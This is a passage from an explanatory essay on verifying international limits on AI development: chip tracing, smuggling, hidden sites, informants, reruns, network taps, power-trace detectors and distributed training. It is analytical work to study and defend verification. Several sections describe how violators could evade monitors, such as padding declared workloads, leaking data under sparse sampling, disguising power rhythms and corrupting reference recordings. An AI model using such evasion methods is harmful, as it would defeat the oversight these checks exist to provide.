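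None of this accounts for chips that companies sold before the agreement. For those, the verifier has to subtract the chips it can trace from the number produced, much as a nuclear inspector does with plutonium. With the figures above, 20.2 million minus 15.7 million leaves 4.5 million. Of these, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace much of the remainder and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would set only a loose limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a million chips would fill five data centres the size of xAI's Colossus, which has about 200,000 according to the Federation of American Scientists. A 5% error in the production figures would add or remove another million chips, and finding a chip's owner doesn't show where the chip is.

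### What smuggling shows about chip records

Chip smuggling is evidence of how well governments can track chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

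Trade records can reveal individual cases. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. Together, the shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at roughly $31,000 each, or less than 0.1% of the estimated total. According to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, American officials have also hidden location trackers in some shipments, but only in those they already suspected.

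As a result, outsiders lack a reliable total to subtract from. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question in its title unanswered and tries to settle it both by counting every chip China could have obtained and by working back from the compute Chinese AI models would need.

An agreement would help because it would oblige China to declare which chips it has, something it doesn't have to do now. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, whose owners would have little reason to leave them out of a declaration. But because of the same gap in the records, a government that wanted a secret project would also have a stock of chips that no seller could trace to it.

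### How much could a prepared government hide?

The most detailed public estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants an agreement to work. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control AI development together and so delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes this plan, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

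The project estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that the United States also carries out its side of the plan competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone discovers the effort.

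Discussions of the plan often quote a different figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. The project puts the world's total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Its median of 1.5 million hidden is 0.75% of that total, so the governments would trace more than 99%. The two sets of figures are compatible only if 98.5% is close to the worst case. The table compares the figures and converts them to power, at 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for H100 servers and 0.66 for recent ones.

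| | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Power with H100 servers | Power with recent servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the estimate | 200,000 | 0.1% | 260 MW | 130 MW |
| Secret project in one version of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 650 MW | 330 MW |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1,950 MW | 990 MW |
| High end of the estimate | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 3,640 MW | 1,850 MW |
| Remainder if 98.5% is traced | 3 million | 1.5% | 3,900 MW | 1,980 MW |

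Chips in 2029 should need less power than this. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents running on 395 megawatts in 2028, excluding cooling. With equally efficient chips and 20% more power for cooling, the median project would draw about 790 megawatts.

Astral Codex Ten also says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in monitored sites. This doesn't follow, because the project's percentages are shares of the world's computing power. If China had 10% of the world's computing power and hid 1.5% of the world's total, it would be hiding 15% of its own.

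Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, say about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. This is easy to confuse with the figures above, but it describes where the chips are now, and a government with a year to prepare could move some of them.

Even the low end of the estimate is far above the 10 megawatts at which satellites become useful for detection. If it were housed at a single site, the median project would be among the largest data centres in the world. The project's figures measure how many chips China could take without leaving clear proof, which is a different problem from running them unnoticed for years.

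Dividing the chips among many buildings would make each building harder to find, but not necessarily the project as a whole. At 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, the median project would need 150 sites. If a verifier had a 1% chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, it would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. With a 5% chance per site, it would almost certainly find one, and would then know to look for more. The chances would not be fully independent, since the same disguise might work at every site. This estimate also doesn't address whether scattered sites could train one model efficiently.

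The AI Futures Project thinks that others would very likely detect a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but it is less sure of this than of the plan's other safeguards. Members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and they list the subject among those that most need further work.

### Would a small hidden share matter?

The project tolerates some hidden chips mainly because they would not be enough to catch up with the open projects. In the version of the scenario where a secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, about half of the world's 200 million are used for open AI research and development. The open projects therefore have about 200 times as much computing power, which the team considers a key driver of progress. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that even a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power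 would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Better training methods could leak to the secret project and speed it up, which is one reason the plan prefers to make progress with more chips instead of new methods.

This argument works for an agreement under which declared projects keep advancing, but it is much weaker for an outright ban, which leaves no declared project to stay ahead of a hidden one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, which 200,000 H100s at 40% of top speed could exceed in about three and a half hours. In 90 days, the same chips could perform more computation than Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 needed. The hidden share that would be tolerable under Plan A would seriously violate a stricter agreement.

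### Underground sites and private power

A state could put a site underground, where satellites can't photograph the cooling equipment, and give it its own power supply. Iraq hid the power cables to its enrichment plant, and Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. The AI Futures Project tested its plan against a scenario in which China runs a secret project beneath a hydroelectric dam.

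Even at an underground site, the heat from a hundred megawatts of computing has to leave the ground somewhere, and the digging produces earth and traffic before the site can operate. Sensors can also pick up vibrations from compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten classify these sensors as a tool for confirming a suspicion, because the sensors have to be near the site and a builder could dampen the vibrations. They expect little from monitoring internet traffic, since most of a training run's communication stays inside the data centre.

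A state that builds a new underground complex therefore takes longer, spends more, and risks attracting attention while it digs. A state that uses an existing industrial building avoids the digging, but it has to explain why the building needs so much power. Either option is possible for a large country, and both are easier for smaller projects, but people who work at the site could still reveal it.

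### Would somebody talk?

A large data centre involves builders, electricians, chip suppliers and engineers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, because these methods have a strong record elsewhere and can check many kinds of claim, including how many chips a factory has made. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, a research institute that advocates halting advanced AI development, concludes that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret.

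Foreign spies might also get into a secret site. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found even the most advanced American data centres vulnerable to sabotage and the theft of models. In the known cases, though, the spies already knew where the site was.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important as AI floods the world with disinformation and noise. But it also mentions that security services may use AI to predict where foreign case officers will operate.

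A simple model shows how much depends on the number of people and how likely they are to talk. If each person has the same chance p of exposing the project in a given year, independently of the others, then:

chance that the secret survives = (1 − p)^(people × years)

If p is one in a thousand, a project with 1,000 people has a 5% chance of staying secret for three years, while one with 100 people has a 74% chance. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect informants to become less useful as sites shrink, because fewer people work at them.

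The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that p can be far lower. If it employed 30,000 people on average, it accumulated about half a million person-years before Pasechnik's defection revealed its scale. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would have a more than 99% chance of staying secret for three years. The comparison is rough because most Soviet staff could not travel and many knew only their own part of the work, while AI engineers today can more easily change employers or move abroad. A government serious about secrecy would try to restrict them in the same way, but the sudden disappearance of several hundred well-known researchers from public work might attract attention.

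Informants are most useful in combination with the other evidence. A defector's story may be false, as Curveball's was, but outsiders can partly check a claim that a particular building contains 50,000 AI chips. They can look for cooling equipment in old satellite images, compare the heat from the building's roof with the heat from neighbouring roofs, and ask the electricity company or the chip suppliers for records. Western governments watched Fordow for years in much this way before they revealed its existence.

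## Can an inspector tell what a known data centre is computing?

Inspectors who walk through a declared data centre can count the chips, but they can't see whether the chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors had much the same difficulty with the fermenters at Al Hakam, the plant where Iraq claimed to make animal feed. Workload verification, or checking what declared chips are used for, is the AI counterpart of inspecting a dual-use factory like Al Hakam.

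A computer with the same program and data can repeat last month's computation, which makes the inspector's job easier. An inspector of a fermentation plant can't do the same to find out whether last month's batch was feed or anthrax. In many proposals, the operator keeps records of what its chips did, and the verifier reruns some of the work to check whether the records are true. But the records contain the model and its training data, which are the things an AI company least wants a rival to see.

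### Snapshots of a training run

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed an early version of this idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model. The basic software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model the chip was working on. The chip could store just a hash of the snapshot, which is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the file or, in practice, create a different file with the same code.

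The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. An inspector who found a hash on a chip could ask which run it came from. The verifier would take one intermediate version from the transcript, repeat the next stretch of training and check that the result matched the next version. To disguise a banned model with a false transcript, a developer would have to produce one that also passed this check.

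Snapshots don't need to be frequent, because a large run occupies many chips for weeks. If each chip has a 1% chance of saving a snapshot on any given day, ten chips that all spend thirty days on the same run have about a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot of it between them.

Shavit's plan also required governments to track chips, so that nobody could collect a large stock that lacked the special software. The owner could weaken the plan, because it keeps the chips in its own building and may find a way to alter them. Researchers have since looked for methods that also use equipment outside the chip.

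### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the American research organisation RAND, divides the whole task of verification into four checks. It covers only computing that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. Owners would declare their large groups of chips and what they used them for, and the verifier would test whether the declarations were accurate and complete.

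| What the verifier checks | An example of a violation |
|---|---|
| The declared work took place as described | An operator trains a model and reports it as customer service |
| The declared work obeys the rules | An operator openly releases a model that lacks a required approval, hoping nobody will notice |
| The declared chips did nothing else | An operator runs a secret job alongside the declared ones |
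| There are no undeclared groups of chips | A government conceals a data centre |

Finding hidden sites requires the outside search methods already described, while the other three checks take place at known sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will try to evade whichever check is least likely to catch it, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Very good checks at declared sites would therefore give a violator more reason to build a hidden site.

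Checking that the chips did nothing else is a form of accounting, much like an inspection of a plutonium plant:

unexplained computing = computing the chips could have done − declared computing

Ten thousand H100s can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the declared work accounts for 6.9 million, the chips may have been idle for the other 300,000 chip-hours, or they could have performed about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of top speed. Three months of such undeclared work would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed.

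An operator could also hide undeclared work by exaggerating how much computing its declared work required. If it reports that a job took 200 chips when 100 would have been enough, it can use the other 100 for something else. The verifier therefore needs its own estimate of how efficiently each job could have run. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research.

### Rerunning a random sample

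The verifier can't afford to repeat everything a large data centre does, but it doesn't have to. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, then:

chance of catching at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of a site's records are false. Checking 100 records gives a 63% chance of finding a false one, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks give a 26% chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. These chances are almost the same whether the site has a hundred thousand records or a billion.

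The formula works only if the operator can't predict which records the verifier will choose, and can't change them afterwards. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that meets both conditions. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of the work as it happens, and the operator commits to the records, for example by handing over their hashes. The verifier picks a random sample only after this commitment, and computers with no outside connection check it.

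A violator who needs only a few false records has a better chance of escaping detection. If the verifier reruns one answer in 10,000, the operator could slip in thousands of false answers before it should expect to be caught, and the chance of catching it reaches 95% only at about 30,000. At 1,000 tokens each, that many false answers could carry about 120 megabytes of secret data out of the building. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 800 times as much, or 100 gigabytes, even at one byte per parameter. Sampling at this rate would therefore make it very hard to smuggle out a whole model disguised as answers, though short secrets could still get through.

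Running the same computation twice doesn't always give the same result. Chips round off numbers after each step, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits, and one different word early in a model's answer can change everything after it. If 1% of accurately reported answers failed to match when rerun, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms. Operators can use software that fixes the order of the steps, which usually slows the work somewhat, or record enough detail for the verifier to repeat the original order. Controlling this variation is one of the practical problems Baker and colleagues examine.

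Checking training takes far more computing than checking answers. Checking a 10,000-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model takes one H100 about five seconds at 40% of its top speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 32,000 H100s about 90 days. If the developer saves an intermediate version every hour, an inspector can check one hour of training by rerunning it, which takes 32,000 chip-hours. Three hundred such checks would repeat 14% of the run.

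Saving a version every minute would reduce that to about 0.2%, but the developer would have to store much more data. Training software typically keeps several numbers for each parameter, so one complete version of this model might take up 1.4 terabytes. Hourly versions would fill about 3,000 terabytes over the run, and versions saved every minute would fill about 180,000 terabytes.

### Checking work without seeing it

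To rerun a computation, somebody has to load the operator's model and data onto another computer. The verifier could steal them if it owned that computer, but if the operator owned it, the operator could fake the result. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies directly to data centres, because the model and data needed to show compliance are also the data centre's most valuable secrets.

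Baker and colleagues suggest building small groups of computers whose security both sides can confirm. These computers could take in a great deal of information but release very little, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail". This resembles managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a host hide secrets as long as it settles the inspectors' doubts. The two sides would have to agree on every component. Even a small leak can still matter, because a description of a clever training method is much shorter than a model.

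A zero-knowledge proof might avoid the need for a shared computer. It is a mathematical way to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The operator first commits to a particular model, so that it cannot substitute another one later. The operator can then prove that this model produced a given answer without showing the verifier its parameters.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system of this kind called FlashProve. One purpose is to let customers check that an answer came from the model a company advertises and not from a cheaper substitute, which they can't do today. Anthropic says such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

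The main drawback of zero-knowledge proofs has been the amount of computing they require. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who work on AI policy and cryptography, note that recent studies have judged them promising but impractical for the largest models. The verifier can reduce the computing needed by requesting proofs for only a random sample of answers. If a proof takes a million times as much computing as the answer it covers, proving one answer in a billion adds only 0.1% to the site's work. However, at that rate the operator could expect to give about a billion false answers before being caught, enough to carry a great deal of data out of the site. Proofs that required less computing would let the verifier sample more often.

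### Watching the network

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, so the verifier can check the operator's declarations against independent evidence. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

The amount of traffic also helps distinguish training a model from using one to generate text. In conventional training, each update that the chips exchange covers the whole model, so an update for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A rack generating 100,000 tokens of text a second would send out less than half a megabyte a second.

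A verifier could use this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. If the two sides limited each rack's connection to 10 megabytes a second, a rack could still easily serve text to customers, but sending one full update would take nearly three hours. The limit would be less suitable for models that produce video, because they need a much faster connection. It would also do less to stop training methods designed so that racks rarely exchange data.

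Taps would not show what happens inside one rack, so a verifier would still need another check for jobs small enough to run on one. No one has shown a general way to prove from recorded traffic that a group of chips did only the declared work, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Measuring a whole site's electricity

Training also makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular cycle, about once a second. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange updates. Serving customers produces no such regular cycle, because requests start and finish at different times.

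Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the main supply could find this rhythm. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough. But the rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency would lose it. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a faint tone as its pitch changes.

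In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day. Judging a whole day's readings together works better. The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one succeeded, and its strongest form hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

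In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to produce an equally good model by 93–267%. A violator who needs that much more computing may finish too late for the violation to be worthwhile, even if nobody detects it.

All of these power readings came from a computer model of a data centre, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well a meter would work at a real one. Other equipment with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. The method looks for training in which all the chips work in step, and might miss other kinds of training.

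### Kimpson's experiment on one chip

A sensor on an individual chip picks up much finer detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports measurements from a current probe clamped around a power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100. The probe took nearly 200,000 readings a second, and the recordings cover 23.4 hours of training, inference, idling and ordinary non-AI computing.

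Two earlier studies used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise AI training. According to Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy from measurements of electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% from readings that the chips report about themselves. Both programs did worse against some disguises they had not seen before, and Rahman and Tajdari's caught as few as 43% of cases. Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% with an additional test.

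Kimpson instead trained a program to recognise only the permitted work and flag anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. The permitted work was reading users' prompts, writing answers and idling. Kimpson used separate recordings of writing and idling to set the threshold for how unusual a five-second stretch had to be before it was flagged. An alarm began when at least three of five consecutive stretches exceeded the threshold.

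The results were very good under these conditions:

- The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways.
- It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference during a separate day of testing. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.
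- It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The program monitored the chip generating answers for less than half an hour and raised no alarm, which is consistent with a true rate as high as six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prompt reading, and all 188 hidden episodes used the same type of disguise. Kimpson measured the 99.9% on recordings made while developing the method, so the 188 episodes are the better test.

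### When the reference recording is wrong

This method depends on the recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. When the reference left out idling, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can tell that something has gone wrong.

Failures that raise no alarm are more worrying. In one test, the program had learned only what writing answers looked like, but the recordings used to set its threshold also included idling. The program scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training too. The monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. An operator could cause the same failure by secretly running some training while the verifier was making the recordings, since the program might then classify training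 as normal.

A remote verifier could not have told the broken monitor from a working one at an honest site. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves and checking whether the alarm goes off. Kimpson tried this with recordings of undisguised training. The monitor with a threshold raised by idling flagged 0.17% of the training, while the working one flagged all of it. But a monitor with a slightly corrupted reference could still catch undisguised training and miss disguised training, so inspectors would have to test with both.

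The same problem arises in proposals to check nuclear warheads against a template, a set of measurements from a genuine warhead. Kimpson notes that the hard part there is showing that the template is authentic. A verifier of AI work would need to watch the chip closely enough during the reference recording to be sure that nothing else was running. One session would probably not be enough, because in a smaller test, a reference made from a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

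### From one chip to a whole data centre

Kimpson tested a single chip, while a large data centre has about 100,000 or more. The test model had 168 million parameters, about one six-hundredth as many as the 100-billion-parameter example. Frontier models run across many chips at once, and a commercial site may serve dozens of them to customers whose demands change by the hour. The verifier would need recordings of every permitted kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how quickly that task grows.

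Monitoring each chip separately would also multiply false alarms. If each of 100,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the site would generate more than 11,000 an hour. No team of inspectors could follow these up, so the verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips behaving strangely at the same time. A large training run would produce such a pattern, but an innocent software update might too.

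An alarm would not prove a violation, because the program detects any undeclared work. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI computing that nobody had declared, the program was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm with an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions and further checks before anyone accuses the operator. Rerunning the records from the relevant hour would be an obvious next step.

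Power measurements and reruns complement each other because they fail for different reasons. Forged records might survive a spot check, but the declared work would also have to match the electricity the chips used, so the operator would have to deceive both checks in a consistent way. Kimpson reports that power readings set a much tighter limit on hidden work once the verifier can rerun the declared part.

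### Checks built into chips

In principle, the chip is the best place to observe a computation. Baker and colleagues describe two features that many designers have begun to include. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could be required to keep a log and sign it with a secret digital key. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the hardware, so two parties can combine their secrets for one agreed purpose. For example, a verifier could run its tests on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's files.

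The British government's AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing to test AI models privately, in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. A willing company has no reason to break the system, but a government that intended to violate a treaty would own the building, employ the engineers and have months to take chips apart.

Each side would also have to trust the chips' manufacturer. China would hardly trust an American chip to report violations at an American data centre, and the United States would feel the same about a Chinese chip in a Chinese one. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the physical layout of sample chips with published designs to look for hidden changes, but doing this on a large scale needs better methods. Owners might also have to replace older chips that lack secure features. These are strong reasons to add taps and meters first, even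 though built-in checks might eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

### Should inference come first?

Several researchers want to begin with inference-only verification, a narrower task that aims to establish that the monitored chips only run permitted models and don't train new ones. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts it with training verification, which would check that a training run kept to agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. She notes that *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later.

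Inference is easier to verify than training for two reasons. Each answer depends only on a fixed model and a short input, so the verifier can repeat it in seconds, whereas every step of training depends on all the earlier ones. The rule is also simpler, because the verifier needs only a list of approved models and a way to confirm that each answer came from one of them, and doesn't have to judge which kinds of training are acceptable.

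The verifier can also remove things that training needs but inference doesn't. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secretly improved model is lost before anyone can copy it elsewhere. It also suggests rerunning enough of the output to keep secret messages below 0.01% of the available capacity. The article estimates that either measure would probably make training infeasible with current methods, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, assuming AI systems don't greatly speed up the search.

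Lui warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, though she doesn't consider it useless and isn't arguing for an all-out attempt at training verification instead. In her comparison, inference-only checks could support a worldwide pause in training, while training verification would probably be harder to achieve but would let some training continue.

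If governments could verify only that a data centre was running inference, they could agree to little except a complete halt to training at the monitored sites. They could not easily allow a developer to fix a dangerous fault in a model or train a small model for medicine, because the verifier could not tell permitted training from prohibited training. Some governments that would accept a limit on large training runs might refuse a halt. Negotiators might then end up with no agreement, much as the two sides in 1963 gave up on a complete test ban when they could not agree on inspections.

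Inference-only checks would also not stop permitted uses that help development. A declared site could send a hidden site millions of genuine answers as training data. Approved models could also do AI research, so that better training methods were ready when the pause ended. Lifland argues that delaying training runs without slowing research could lead to sudden bursts of progress later, and recommends audited reports from companies on how they divide their computing power.

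These are good reasons to keep working on training verification, but they don't show that it should come first. Inference-only checks are closer to being usable, and most of the equipment they need, such as taps, secure records and trusted computers for rerunning work, would also work for verifying training.

### How ready are the tools?

In a 2025 review that drew on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they had identified. But they expected the technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new hardware, so they could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

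Research has picked up since then. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss reruns, power sensors, confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs. Amodo Design, a company that builds verification hardware, provided the chip and the probe for Kimpson's experiment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company says the field has moved from theory to components and pilots.

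Some components tested in the trials are still far from ready. A memory wipe is meant to prove to the verifier that nothing remains on a rack, but Amodo's first test reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. The proposal to erase new models before anyone can copy them requires a wipe every few minutes. Storage drives may account for much of the gap, and engineers could move them out of the racks, but the remaining memory would still take time to clear.

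Checks on training are less developed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that there is no technical way to verify a training run, so current rules based on training computation rely on companies' own reports. The power measurements come from one chip and from simulations. A convincing trial would need thousands of chips, ordinary customers and an independent team with plenty of time and money to try to cheat.

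*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require governments to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once better tools were available. A shutdown is the easiest state of a known site to verify, because a data centre that draws almost no power can't be computing much. But it would cut off services that more than a billion people use, and governments would be under pressure to switch the chips back on before the tools were ready.

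## What happens when training needs less computing power or is spread over many sites?

Most ways of finding or checking a training run depend on its size. The outward signs of a 42-megawatt run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fade if developers could train an equally capable model with a few hundred chips, or with chips spread across thousands of ordinary offices. Similarly, when centrifuges replaced diffusion plants for enriching uranium, electricity use became a poor guide to a country's output.

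### How quickly the footprint is shrinking

Better training methods and data let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation. Researchers measure this gain by picking a level of ability, usually a test score, and tracking how the least computation needed to reach it changes over time.

Estimates differ widely on how fast the computation needed for training is falling. A 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how much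 less computation later models need to match an ability an earlier model had already reached. The estimates vary partly because companies seldom publish how much computation they used.

Some of the efficiency gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation. The 3% leaves out the computation used to train the larger model, so it exaggerates scientific progress. But it is realistic for a verifier's purposes, because larger models already exist and a violator could train on their output.

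Some of the gain may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large runs more than small ones, which were a new model design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of size. If so, a cap on the size of training runs might also slow the fall in the computation that training needs. The evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger.

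Chips improve more slowly. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that computation per dollar grows by 37% a year, and computation per watt has grown at a similar rate, about 40%. If the computation needed falls threefold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much per watt, the power falls by a factor of 4.2 each year:

power after t years = 42 megawatts ÷ 4.2ᵗ

After one year, the run's power demand falls to 10 megawatts, below which satellite searches become unreliable. After about four years, it falls to 0.1 megawatts, a load that ordinary air conditioners can cool. The table gives the dates for other rates.

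| Yearly fall in computation | Yearly gain per watt | Time to reach 10 MW | Time to reach 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 17 months | 5.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 12 months | 4.2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.6-fold | 11 months | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.4-fold | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.4-fold | 4 months | 1.4 years |

The dates hardly change if chips improve faster, but the uncertainty about training methods changes them a great deal. With the newest servers and 8-bit numbers, the run would start at about 11 megawatts, which is already close to the first mark. All these dates are for a model of fixed ability, and the most capable models still need more power every year.

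A small project can already exceed the strictest proposed limit. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are used for each token. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run will take about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on eleven Nvidia racks. That is nearly three times the limit Scher and colleagues propose. The racks draw a little over 100 kilowatts each, or just over a megawatt in total, about as much as a site that looks like a hospital or hotel from outside. Hall writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the project has ten full-time staff and that an earlier change of model design made its training 3.6 times faster.

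Even if nobody breaks a fixed limit, the models that developers can train below it keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model fell threefold each year, a developer could match R1 within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit after about 15 months. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would mean monitoring ever smaller groups of chips.

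### Training over the internet

Developers can also divide a training run among distant sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several large data centres from training across many small ones. Only the second would help to hide a run. Companies might use several large sites because no single place can supply enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run split among a dozen sites, each of which would still be very large.

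An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for the constant exchange of updates in conventional training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and training the model would require about 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years.

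Newer methods exchange updates much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the difference between the new copy and the old one. All the sites apply the average of these differences before they continue training. DiLoCo, a method from Google's AI researchers, allowed up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Sites can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part over the internet. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers, they sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

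full block = 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed block = 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

Compression made each update 146 times smaller. A compressed update for the whole model was about two gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can send in under three minutes. Participants saved what the compression left out and added it to later updates.

The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but scored slightly lower than Llama 2 on two tests of common sense. The next table compares this training run with others.

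| Run | How the developer trained it | Parameters | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
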